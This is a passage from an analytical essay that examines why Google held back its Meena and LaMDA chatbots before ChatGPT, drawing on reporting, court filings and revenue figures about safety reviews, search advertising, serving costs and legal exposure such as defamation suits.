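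Google's own staff have given similar accounts. Mitchell sometimes wrote code for product teams herself because they had no engineers assigned to safeguards. A former employee told Bloomberg that managers discouraged work on fairness because it interfered with "real work". The Ethical AI team had some successes. After one of its members spoke privately with an engineer, Gmail stopped suggesting replies that assumed an engineer was a man. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service, although Microsoft and Amazon had sold broader ones for years.

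These successes came from persuasion or from a review that executives supported. If the ethicists could not block a chatbot on their own, either senior executives agreed that it should wait, or the request stalled among the many people who had to approve it.

### The January 2023 slides

Pichai responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red" emergency that overturned existing plans. He also invited Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had been largely absent since 2019, to discuss the company's AI products. They reviewed the strategy and approved plans to add more chatbot features to Search. The Advanced Technology Review Council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

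In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal slide presentation that set out what Google intended to do. The company planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a version of Search with chatbot features. To get them out in time, it changed its approval process in three ways:

- A fast track called the "Green Lane" pushed the employees who checked for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly.
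- Google would find ways for teams developing AI to review their own work.
- It would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept.

These changes are quite different. The Green Lane might only have removed waiting time, which a company can do without becoming less careful. Letting teams review themselves took some power from independent reviewers. Accepting more risk lowered the standard, so a product that failed in November could pass in January without improvement.

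According to the slides, Google's priorities for the chatbot version of Search were getting facts right, ensuring safety and eliminating misinformation. For other products, it would try to reduce, but not entirely prevent, hate, toxicity, danger and misinformation, for instance by blocking certain words.

This distinction made sense, because people are more likely to rely on a false answer from a search engine than on a strange line in a story. But Google did not need ChatGPT to make it, and could have set a lower standard for a writing assistant in 2021. Dean has said that executives judged chatbots from a search perspective, and the slides show that they could stop doing so within weeks.

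Google loosened its standards while its safety problems were still unsolved. According to an analysis it had compiled, its tools for identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content performed worse than OpenAI's reported figures in every category, and worse than people. The slides also listed legal risks, so Google's leaders knew about several kinds of danger when they decided to move faster.

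The presentation is stronger evidence than most of the interviews because Google wrote it for internal use within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before anyone had to explain Bard's faults to the public. It directly shows only Google's policy after ChatGPT, but a plan to accept more risk implies that the company had accepted less before.

### How Bard got through

In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, told its members that they might have to compromise. Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready. Products still needed 100 percent on child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said a product might not need 99 percent and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough to launch, Bloomberg reported.

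It is unclear exactly what those percentages measured. If they were pass rates on test cases, lowering the threshold from 99 to 85 percent would have allowed up to fifteen times as many failures. Gennai's reason was the need to speed up releases, and she did not cite new evidence that bias did less harm than the team had thought.

Employees who tested Bard before its release found serious faults. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that when asked how to land a plane, it regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash. A third found that its answers about scuba diving could get someone killed. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an employee's post appealing for Bard not to be launched, and many of them agreed that its answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

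In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

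Wired's *Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI* (2025) gave a similar account. The Responsible Innovation team, about a dozen people, would normally have spent months testing a new system for bias and other faults, but Google shortened the process for Bard and overruled objections that would have delayed the launch. Google told Wired that no team with a role in approving or blocking a launch had recommended against launching.

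These statements can all be true. Individual reviewers may have concluded that Bard was not ready, while their team's leader passed on the risks without recommending a stop. In that case, the disagreement is about what counts as a team's recommendation. Either way, the people who had examined Bard's risks could not stop senior executives from releasing it.

The Information reported that after Bard opened to the public, legal reviews of new features could start and finish in a day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare was ready in a week. Faster approvals were only part of the reason, since several hundred people were now working on Bard. New features are also easier to approve than a new product. Still, if lawyers could finish in a day, much of the time that earlier reviews took was probably spent waiting, or on scrutiny that Google no longer considered worth the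 delay.

### What changed in those weeks

The technology was still unsafe in March 2023, and Bard still made things up. Google promised continued training and better guardrails, and some employees believed Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But Google was asking its reviewers to accept known problems sooner, not to confirm that they had been fixed.

Like AI Test Kitchen, Bard opened with a waitlist and warnings. If those measures made an imperfect chatbot acceptable in March 2023, they could have done so in 2022. But Bard let users ask about almost anything, while AI Test Kitchen limited them to three exercises.

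Google's competition had changed. OpenAI had a popular product, Microsoft was preparing to put similar technology into its search engine, and smaller companies such as You.com and Perplexity already offered search through a chatbot. If Google waited now, it risked losing users as well as missing an opportunity.

Public tolerance probably changed too, though it is harder to measure. In the Washington Post article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Google employee said that people saw OpenAI as fresher, with "fewer sins to pay for", and let it get away with more for now. That tolerance might not have extended to Google, but its leaders decided that the public might forgive the faults of new products if Google called them "experiments", according to Bloomberg's sources. Their decision is good evidence of reputational caution, because the label can soften the reaction to a dangerous answer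 about scuba diving but does little to correct it.

As the earlier launch calculation showed, the reversal alone cannot establish Google's motive. The way Google changed its standards is better evidence, and it counts against the idea that principle alone had kept the chatbots back. ChatGPT's popularity might have given reviewers a principled reason to approve a chatbot by convincing them that chatbots were more beneficial than they had realized, but Gennai's remarks and the slides both emphasized speed.

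For years, Google refused to sell face recognition services that Microsoft and Amazon offered, but it changed its chatbot policy within weeks of OpenAI releasing one. Google may have judged face recognition more dangerous, since governments could use it for surveillance. But staying out of that market also meant losing only some Cloud revenue, while holding back chatbots might have threatened Search, its main business.

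### What the speed implies about inertia

Gilbert's research on newspapers predicted that a threatened company would move money and people quickly but keep its routines. Google did move people quickly, but it also rewrote its approval rules within about seven weeks of ChatGPT's release. Executives evidently had the power to loosen the reviews, so bureaucracy was not an insurmountable obstacle to releasing a chatbot.

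The council met, reviewers assessed Bard, and senior leaders made the final decision, as they would have for a difficult case in 2020. Google kept these steps but allowed less time for them and changed which answers counted as good enough. Gilbert would have predicted only part of this.

Google moved quickly after ChatGPT, but inertia could still have delayed its chatbots before then. Executives who can override a slow process may leave it in place for years if nothing forces them to examine it. OpenAI's GPT-3 attracted wide attention in 2020, and De Freitas and Shazeer left the following year, but neither event led to a code red. A chatbot proposal could therefore have stayed in review until a crisis made an executive ask for it.

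That kind of inertia depends on what Google's leaders thought they would lose by waiting. The reviews made it easy for Google to wait, but they do not explain why its leaders were content to do so. If Pichai had believed in 2021 that a chatbot would soon attract millions of users, he could have ordered a fast track then, as he did after ChatGPT.

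## Search advertising: what Google stood to lose

Google's leaders may have been content to wait because search brought in more than half the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2023) lists revenue from "Google Search & other", most of it from ads shown with search results, as about $149 billion in 2021 and $162 billion in 2022, or 57 percent of Alphabet's 2022 total. Losing even 1 percent of the 2022 amount would have cost about $1.6 billion a year, and a free chatbot would have earned nothing to offset the loss.

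Advertisers generally pay Google when someone clicks on a search ad. A page of results suits this business because users compare several links, some of which are ads. A single answer takes up space where ads could go, and a reader satisfied with it has less reason to click on anything.

How much ad revenue Google would likely lose depends on the question. Few companies would pay to reach someone asking how tall Mount Everest is. But someone searching for trainers is often ready to compare products and prices, as TechCentral.ie's *Google looks for ways to recoup billions invested in AI* pointed out.

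### The cost of an answer

A generated answer also cost more to serve than a page of links. A search engine indexes the web in advance, so when a query arrives it only has to look up likely pages and rank them. A language model has to run its network again for every word or part of a word it writes. LaMDA also drafted several replies for each one it sent. *Rethinking Search*, a 2021 paper by Metzler, Tay and two other Google researchers, warned that models with very many parameters were "difficult to serve in practice".

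The cost of generating answers differs from lost advertising, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 searches are commercial and earn 25 cents each, while the rest earn nothing. A page of links costs 0.2 cents to serve, and a generated answer that replaces it costs 2 cents.

| What users get | Ad revenue | Serving cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links for every search | $50.00 | $2.00 | $48.00 |
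| Answers for every search, with a fifth of ad revenue lost | $40.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Answers for the 800 non-commercial searches only | $50.00 | $16.40 | $33.60 |

A company that generates answers only for non-commercial searches keeps all its ad revenue, but its revenue after serving costs still falls by 30 percent. Cost was therefore a commercial reason to go slowly even if chatbots took no revenue from ads. Serving costs have since become less of an obstacle. In his Cheeky Pint interview, Pichai said that Google's smaller Flash models had about 90 percent of the capability of its Pro models and were much faster and more efficient to serve.

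Neither cost nor lost advertising would have been a good reason to refuse a small trial. A few thousand outside testers would not have visibly affected search revenue, and Google was already paying to run LaMDA for thousands of employees.

### A proposal to replace the links

Google researchers publicly discussed replacing ranked links. In May 2021, the month Pichai introduced LaMDA, Metzler and colleagues published a paper arguing that people with a question want to consult an expert, but that search engines give them a list of documents and leave them to find the answer.

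Their example was a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returned relevant documents with short extracts. A language model wrote a clear answer but gave no sources, so the reader could not tell how far to trust it. The researchers wanted a system that would write the answer and cite its evidence.

To build it, they proposed replacing the separate index with a single model that would learn both the contents of the documents and the source of each piece of information. The model could then answer questions, find pages or summarize them. Ordinary language models could not do this because they learned how words relate to one another but not where a claim originated. The researchers called such models "dilettantes" because their knowledge was superficial.

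This plan was radical for a company whose business depended on links, though it threatened less advertising than it might seem to. Metzler and colleagues thought links suited people who wanted to reach a particular website or shop online. They proposed generated answers mainly for people seeking information, whose searches are usually worth less to advertisers. They also included a disclaimer that the paper was a research proposal and not a plan for any Google product.

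The obstacles they described included hallucination, bias, and the difficulty of teaching a model to cite sources and of adding new documents to a model already trained. These technical problems would have delayed a chatbot version of Search even at a company with no ads to protect.

The paper is modest evidence against the idea that Google suppressed all talk of replacing its main product. Google had shown in the dispute with Gebru it was willing to block research it disliked, yet it allowed this paper. But publishing an idea puts no revenue at risk, so an executive could have welcomed the research and still opposed a launch.

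### What employees said about advertising

Employees also sent memos for years suggesting that Google add chat to Search. These memos are the clearest sign that Google had the idea early, but the article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer doesn't name anyone who rejected them. The employees mentioned lost ad space as a reason for Google to be careful, which is weaker evidence than an executive giving it as the reason for a refusal.

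A former Google AI researcher gave a different explanation in the same article, saying that Google did not want the responsibility of giving people a single authoritative answer and had been slow and cautious even with earlier features such as Instant Answers. Google still answered some questions directly, through Instant Answers and through Knowledge Panels, which Metzler and colleagues described as displaying basic facts on the results page. These answers probably cost Google little ad revenue, because simple factual questions attract few ads.

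The Wall Street Journal's sources came closer to describing what executives thought when they said that public demonstrations seemed a risk to both search advertising and Google's reputation. A demonstration replaces very few searches, so it would most directly hurt advertising by making Google look unreliable and reducing people's trust in its search results. If the sources meant this, executives were protecting advertising revenue by protecting the company's reputation, and cannibalization had little to do with it. They may also have feared that a popular demonstration would create pressure to launch a product that competed with Search.

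Google's other commercial worry was that generated answers would affect other people's websites. According to Fox Business, executives said that Google had to use generative AI in search results without upsetting website owners, partly by including links to sources. If answers left websites with too few visitors, Google would worsen its long-running disputes with publishers, whose pages its search engine depends on. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Search, said in February 2023 that Google had been "very careful to take care of the ecosystem concerns". This is a good reason to move slowly in Search, but not to withhold a chatbot that writes stories.

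Nick Frosst, who worked at Google Brain before co-founding the AI start-up Cohere, offered a less sinister explanation for how an existing business can hold back a new one. He told the Post that large companies generally focused on using AI to improve the huge businesses they already had. Christensen and Bower had described the same pattern, in which a new product gets too few resources even though nobody vetoes it. Frosst had a competing company to promote, but his description fits what Google did with BERT.

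### Evidence from United States v. Google

In October 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice and eleven states sued Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly in search. The case put Google's executives under oath and its internal documents before a judge. The court ruled against Google in 2024, finding that the company had paid billions of dollars to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In 2025 it held a hearing on remedies, and generative AI became a central subject.

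The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on 2 September, contains the best direct evidence that Google has worried about cannibalization:

- Sissie Hsiao, who had run Google's Gemini chatbot, testified that the company tracked the "cannibalization" of Search by chatbots. She said that Gemini was not yet diverting a significant number of queries.
- Hsiao also described Google's desire to have Gemini send people with commercial queries to Search, where it could earn money from ads. Gemini itself carried none.
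- A Google presentation said that chatbots were changing the search landscape and that the company had to create new ways for people to reach Search, including from inside chatbots.

This testimony shows that Google considered its chatbot partly in terms of search revenue. It measured the effect and tried to steer valuable queries back to Search while continuing to offer the chatbot. But Hsiao said that Gemini had failed if users had to search after using it, and that it sent little if any meaningful traffic to Search.

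The evidence is also too recent to settle why Google held back Meena and LaMDA. The presentation dates from May 2023, according to the list of exhibits in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025). Almost all the Google documents on the list, including "Are LLMs impacting Search usage?" (May 2024) and "Search Ads/AI" (September 2024), were written in 2023 or later, when ChatGPT already had millions of users. Google may have started tracking the danger because ChatGPT had revealed it. The launch rule that Sottiaux described would be more relevant evidence, but he has not published it.

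The earlier trial in the case, held in 2023 on Google's liability, offers a small piece of evidence on the other side. No witness testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines, although such testimony would have helped Google show that it faced competition. If its executives had spent the previous three years holding back chatbots because they expected them to replace Search, one might expect some trace of that belief in their testimony. However, they could have feared a slower decline, or that Google's own chatbot would reduce its revenue, which would not have helped its defense.

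### Chatbots that did not compete with ads

Pichai told Cheeky Pint that BERT and MUM produced some of the biggest improvements in search quality of that period. This is good evidence that Google didn't neglect its own invention, but it does little to rebut the claim that Google feared cannibalizing its search ads. BERT made the page of links and the ads on it more useful, so a company determined to protect its advertising would also have used it.

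The chatbots that posed little threat to advertising are better counter-evidence. Meena chatted about films and told jokes, and LaMDA could pretend to be a planet. According to the court, people tend to choose chatbots over search engines for uses such as companionship, brainstorming, homework help, and writing text and computer code. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem probably would not otherwise have clicked on a search ad.

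Google could also have put LaMDA in Google Assistant without much risk to revenue, because people mostly used Assistant for basic tasks and a home speaker has no page of links to replace. Or it could have tried to keep a chatbot away from shopping questions, much as it limited one AI Test Kitchen demo to talking about dogs.

If Google had been worried only about advertising, it should have been quicker to release chatbots that didn't threaten Search ads than one that answered questions. But it refused to release even Meena to outside researchers, and it didn't offer the public LaMDA in Assistant before ChatGPT launched. The fear of losing ad revenue therefore explains Google's caution about Search better than it explains these decisions.

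Executives might have replied that people would bring their questions to any good chatbot, whatever its makers intended. Later testimony supports this. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in court in 2025 that asking questions was one of the main uses of the product. De Freitas and Shazeer may have unintentionally added to the worry by predicting a revolution in search, because a more convincing prediction would have made their chatbot look more dangerous to anyone responsible for advertising.

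This reply is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Google's leaders underestimated demand for chatbots, since a product that few people want cannot take many searches away from Google. Executives may have disagreed, and even those who doubted that chatbots would become popular might have worried about a small chance of losing a $162 billion business. Still, evidence that Google failed to foresee the demand makes it less likely that a strong fear of cannibalization held it back.

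### Search revenue after AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google has since added generated answers to Search, which tests in practice how they affect advertising. AI Overviews, introduced in 2024, are short summaries that appear above the links for some queries. AI Mode, which followed in 2025, is much closer to a chatbot because users can ask long questions and follow-up questions.

Search revenue has continued to grow. It was $49.4 billion in the third quarter of 2024, according to Axios' *Amid AI spending surge, Alphabet delivers on core products* (2024), and $63.35 billion two years later, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The 2026 figure is 28 percent higher than the 2024 figure and 56 percent higher than the quarterly average for 2022.

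AI Overviews seem to have encouraged people to search more. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Search, testified that queries in the United States had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent since the overviews launched. The court also cited some evidence that features like AI Overviews made people less likely to click ordinary links, although, according to a Google document, pages linked inside an overview got more clicks than they would have as ordinary results.

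Google earns nothing from clicks on ordinary links, so a fall in those clicks hurts websites but does not directly hurt Google. The relevant measure of cannibalization is clicks on ads, which rose 8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while the average price per click rose 4 percent, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together they account for the 12 percent growth in search revenue over the year (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12).

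How AI answers affect ad revenue seems to depend on their format. Shashi Thakur, a Google advertising executive, told reporters in May 2025 that searches with AI Overviews earned money "at the same rate" as the same searches without them. AI Mode has earned less. In October 2026 Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that rapid growth in AI Mode had held back search revenue because of its "lower monetization", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Ads In AI Mode Earning Less Than Traditional Search Ads*.

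Google reported the fastest growth in search queries in five years, yet search revenue growth slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. Alphabet's shares fell by about 13 percent the day after it announced the results, although investors were also worried about its spending on AI.

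Schindler gave several reasons for the slowdown and called exchange rates the largest. In Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, an analyst who sells measurements of companies' visibility in AI answers noted that AI Mode was the only cause likely to grow as more people used it. According to the same article, currency movements added about one percentage point to Alphabet's growth in the second quarter and almost nothing in the third, while Search growth fell by five points. Exchange rates may have affected Search more than the rest of the company, so AI Mode did not necessarily cause much of the remaining drop. Google has not said how much it caused.

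Google can gain revenue from AI Mode even if each query earns less than an ordinary search. Suppose an AI Mode query earns 40 percent as much. Ten of them then earn as much as four ordinary searches, so Google's revenue rises if fewer than four of the ten replaced an ordinary search and falls if more than four did. Schindler said that most AI Mode queries were additional, but that could still mean more than four in ten were replacements. Google has published neither the exact share nor the earnings per query. Schindler also said that many AI Mode queries came from people in the early stages of deciding what to buy, whose ordinary searches would probably have earned Google less too.

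### What the growth does not show

Revenue growth since 2024 shows that generated answers have not destroyed search advertising, though a pessimist in 2021 might have expected them to. The growth is much weaker evidence about whether Google's executives were pessimists at the time. They had to decide without knowing how people would use chatbots or whether ads would work beside generated answers. AI Mode suggests that it would have been reasonable to worry about earning less per question.

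Google also had some control over how much revenue its new products put at risk. It shows AI Overviews only on searches where it thinks they improve the page, and it kept the links and ads below them. It launched its general chatbot separately from Search. If it had replaced every results page with LaMDA in 2021, it might have lost far more. The later figures cannot show what that would have done to revenue, but they suggest Google had safer ways to introduce the technology than executives may have realized.

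By the time Google introduced these products, waiting no longer protected its searches from chatbots. Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT was receiving about 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini about 140 million. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were using chatbots. Google's revenue was still growing, but any searches it lost were now more likely to go to ChatGPT than to Gemini.

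In 2026, Pichai said that AI was "far from a zero-sum game" for Search because people can do more with each new technology and will use it more. He said this after several years of growth, so it is weak evidence of what he believed in 2021. Hsiao's 2025 testimony better illustrates how Google could fear losing business to chatbots while still growing. She said that chatbots had not yet taken commercial queries from Search but might do so as they improved. Google had found no serious loss, but it was already trying to send its chatbot's most valuable questions back to the search results page, where it showed ads.

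## Legal exposure: what the lawyers could fear

Google has a legal defense for its search links that it may lack for a chatbot's answers. If a linked page falsely calls someone a thief, American law generally holds the page's author responsible, not Google. If Google's chatbot writes the accusation, the victim may have no one to sue except Google.

### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, protects an online service by stopping courts from treating it as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. That protection does not cover information the service helped to create.

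The Supreme Court discussed the difference between copying text and writing it on 21 February 2023, in Gonzalez v. Google, a case about YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. Eric Schnapper, who argued against Google, accepted that the company would not be liable for a search extract that said "John Doe is a shoplifter", because Google had not written it. Malcolm Stewart, who argued for the US government, said YouTube would be liable if it added its own blurb calling John Smith a murderer, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

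A generated answer falls between these cases. It may draw on other people's pages, but it rewords their claims and sometimes adds claims that no page contains. Section 230's definitions cover software that picks, chooses, analyzes or digests content, so Google could argue that a summary is only a digest. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested a limit to that argument when he asked Schnapper to assume that content generated by artificial intelligence goes beyond digesting and has no protection. Artificial intelligence "generates poetry, it generates polemics today", he said. The Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Matt Perault, a technology-policy scholar, argued in Lawfare that the law would not protect text written by AI.

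Gorsuch spoke too late to influence the decisions on Meena and LaMDA. But the law's wording was more than twenty years old when Google built Meena, so its lawyers could have seen the problem from the start. They would have had most to fear from a chatbot that answered questions about real people, because it could defame them. The three exercises in AI Test Kitchen largely avoided that danger; one, for example, was a conversation about dogs. That design is consistent with legal caution, although fear of embarrassment would have led to the same limits.

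### Copyright, privacy and antitrust

Google listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's primary risks in slides it prepared after ChatGPT's release, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald. Google also expected governments to examine its AI products and put more effort into regulating them.

A developer risks infringing copyright when it copies other people's text to train a model, and again if the model later reproduces some of that text. Withholding a chatbot keeps the public from seeing any reproduced passages but does not undo the copying, which Google had already done for Meena and LaMDA. A release could still have increased the risk, because American courts consider commercial use and harm to the original's market when they decide whether copying is fair use.

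Google had more to lose on privacy than a start-up did. In 2011 it settled Federal Trade Commission charges over Buzz, a social network it had added to Gmail. The consent order required a privacy program with independent audits for 20 years and barred Google from misrepresenting how it handled personal data. The next year Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser. A chatbot that people confide in collects sensitive information, so a careless promise about that information could have led to another penalty.

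But the order did not prohibit new products, and no insider has said it delayed a Google chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from Meta, which has its own 2011 agreement with the commission. Its compliance staff checked some AI projects against that agreement before release, according to the Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Antitrust law gave Google a reason to be careful with Search in particular. The European Union had already fined it more than €2 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results, and the Justice Department sued it in October 2020. Generated answers in Search could turn Google's disputes with publishers into antitrust complaints, a risk that a separate chatbot hardly raised.

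The primary risks that the Times reported do not include defamation or injury to users, although both later led to lawsuits. If Google's lawyers had held LaMDA back mainly because it might defame someone, defamation would probably be among them.

### The evidence from before ChatGPT

No known document from 2020 to 2022 shows a Google lawyer advising against releasing Meena or LaMDA, or an executive refusing to release either because of legal risk. The closest is the internal page from 2020 that mentioned legal issues, but it concerned research projects. Google did not cite legal risk among its reasons for withholding a Meena demo. The employees who told the Post that a single direct answer could increase Google's liability were talking about Search, and they spoke after ChatGPT came out.

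The lack of public documents showing that legal fears influenced Google's decisions proves little, because the law usually lets a company keep its lawyers' advice confidential, even in a lawsuit. A memo about lost search revenue has no such protection.

Google's behavior after ChatGPT is better evidence, because a rival's launch should have made little difference if the law alone had held Google back. Google opened Bard in March 2023, a month after Gorsuch cast doubt on its best defense and before American courts had settled who was liable for a chatbot's words. By then, its chief legal officer, Kent Walker, had told the Advanced Technology Review Council to "fast-track AI projects", according to a later complaint against the company that cites The New York Times. Legal risk may have added to Google's other reasons for waiting, but it evidently was not enough to stop a launch that executives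 wanted.

Bard's later delay in the European Union had a clear legal cause. In June 2023 Google postponed the chatbot's launch there after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not received enough information about privacy. People in the United States and Britain could already use Bard, and it reached the EU the following month. By contrast, Google's earlier restraint involved no named regulator or particular legal question, and it kept open-ended conversation from the public everywhere.

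### Defamation suits over Google's AI

We can judge from later lawsuits whether a cautious lawyer would have been right to worry. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That is hard to prove when a chatbot generates a false statement and no employee has seen it. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known the particular answer would probably be false.

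The defense is weaker if someone has complained. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, told Google in December 2023 that Bard was spreading falsehoods about him, including that he was linked to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Starbuck sued in October 2025 over 22 later statements by Google's AI, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. He says he sent Google's legal department two further warnings before any of those 22 statements appeared.

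The complaint also relies on the AI's supposed admission that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck could hardly accuse the AI of constant fabrication and then trust it on this point. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, let the case continue, because Delaware law allows a case past that stage if the plaintiff could possibly win. Google did not rely on Section 230 in any of its three arguments for dismissal, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. The ruling therefore leaves Gorsuch's question unanswered.

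Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google over AI Overviews that it says falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and cited pages that contained no such claim. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. The suit is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River is apparently not a public figure and has evidence of lost business, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google over an AI summary that called him a sex offender and led to a cancelled concert, according to OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

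German courts have more directly addressed the difference between linking and writing, and they disagree. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating false claims about two publishers, PPC Land reported. AI Overviews had connected the publishers to scams. Google argued that users could check the results themselves, but the court rejected this and treated the overviews as the company's own content, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Days later, a Berlin court decided in a different context that an overview is just another search result, for which Google has only limited liability, The Decoder reported. Google said in June that it would appeal the Munich decision, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims*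 (2026).

These cases show that a lawyer in 2021 would have had good reason to worry about false statements. But the sums are small for Google. Wolf River's highest estimate of its losses, $210 million, is about 0.13 percent of Google's search revenue in 2022. A long series of such suits could cost much more, yet Google has kept offering the products while defending and appealing the suits.

### Publishers' suits over AI Overviews

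Publishers have so far had less success with antitrust law. Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, accused Google of forcing them to let AI Overviews use their work to remain in its search results. They said the summaries reduced their traffic and revenue. Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled against Google in the search monopoly case, dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026, according to Reuters' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*. Mehta held that publishers who make their work available for free may expect visitors from Google, but that "an expectation is not an agreement". He had rejected similar claims from another publisher in March. TheWrap's *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* reported that Penske may file its suit again.

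The dismissals do not show that the fear was unreasonable in 2020, when nobody could know how a judge would rule. They also do not resolve any copyright questions, because these were antitrust claims.

### The Character.AI litigation

The most serious claims concern a chatbot that Google did not launch. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Shazeer and De Freitas, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from "Game of Thrones". Her complaint alleges that the founders asked to release LaMDA in 2021 and that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. It also alleges that internal reports had revealed defects in LaMDA and that the start-up's model was "initially built at Google".

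In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. The court had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so its order did not establish them. It reasoned that if Google's own reports showed that LaMDA was defective, Google might have known that Character Technologies was distributing a dangerous product built on the same model. The court also declined to hold, at that point, that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. Google said the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not created, designed or managed any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

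Two Texas families made more detailed accusations in *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024), a complaint over harm to children aged 17 and 11. They allege that Google considered Meena "too dangerous" to release and saw LaMDA as a brand risk it would not take "at least under its own name". They also allege that Google and the founders agreed that the founders would leave temporarily so they could develop the technology outside Google's safety rules and later bring it back.

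The families make the claims about brand risk and the planned departure "on information and belief", a legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes without direct knowledge. Much of the rest comes from the press. The complaint says Google rejected both a public release of LaMDA and its use in Assistant for safety and fairness reasons, but the Wall Street Journal article it cites gives that reason for "at least" one refusal. The alleged plan to leave also fits poorly with the complaint's statement that Pichai personally urged the founders to stay. If internal documents proved the families' claims, those documents would be the best available evidence of why Google waited.

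Some of the supposed internal warnings are not about LaMDA either. Both complaints quote a passage about people reading too much meaning into a machine's text, which comes from a paper on language models in general that Gebru and her colleagues wrote months before Google announced LaMDA. The Texas complaint adds that another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, resigned in 2022 after Google blocked a critical paper, and that he said the company was deploying AI prematurely. If so, he thought Google was not being cautious enough.

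In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, Duffy reported for CNN. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A trial could have put the executives who refused to release LaMDA under oath. The settlements leave unproved the claims that internal reports called the model defective, that Google refused to release it for that reason, and that Character.AI used Google's model.

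### Law as a channel for other fears

Privacy and antitrust risks can give a company reasons to hold back a chatbot that have little to do with the chatbot's safety. These risks might have delayed a particular feature or a launch in a particular country, but no public evidence connects them to Google's refusals to release Meena and LaMDA.

Defamation and injury claims are much harder to separate from the other forms of caution. If a chatbot falsely calls someone a sex offender, it harms that person, embarrasses Google and creates grounds for a lawsuit. A reviewer concerned about any of the three would object to the same answer. The Florida order ties legal and safety concerns even closer together, because the court treated alleged safety reports as possible proof that Google knew of the danger. Once researchers have written down a chatbot's faults, releasing it becomes legally riskier, so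 lawyers can pass the researchers' warnings on to executives as legal advice.

Lawyers took part in Google's launch reviews, so legal objections could easily influence the decision. They probably strengthened the case for waiting, especially in Search. But legal exposure is a weak explanation on its own, because Google released Bard while the main legal questions were still open.

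## Comparisons with other products and other companies

The suspected causes of delay all applied to Google's chatbots at once, while other products and companies faced only some of them. An image generator can embarrass Google but answers few questions that people would otherwise search for, and a small laboratory can fear misuse without having any search advertising to lose. If a product that lacked one of these causes was also held back, that cause isn't needed to explain a delay, though it may still have contributed at Google.

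### Imagen and Parti

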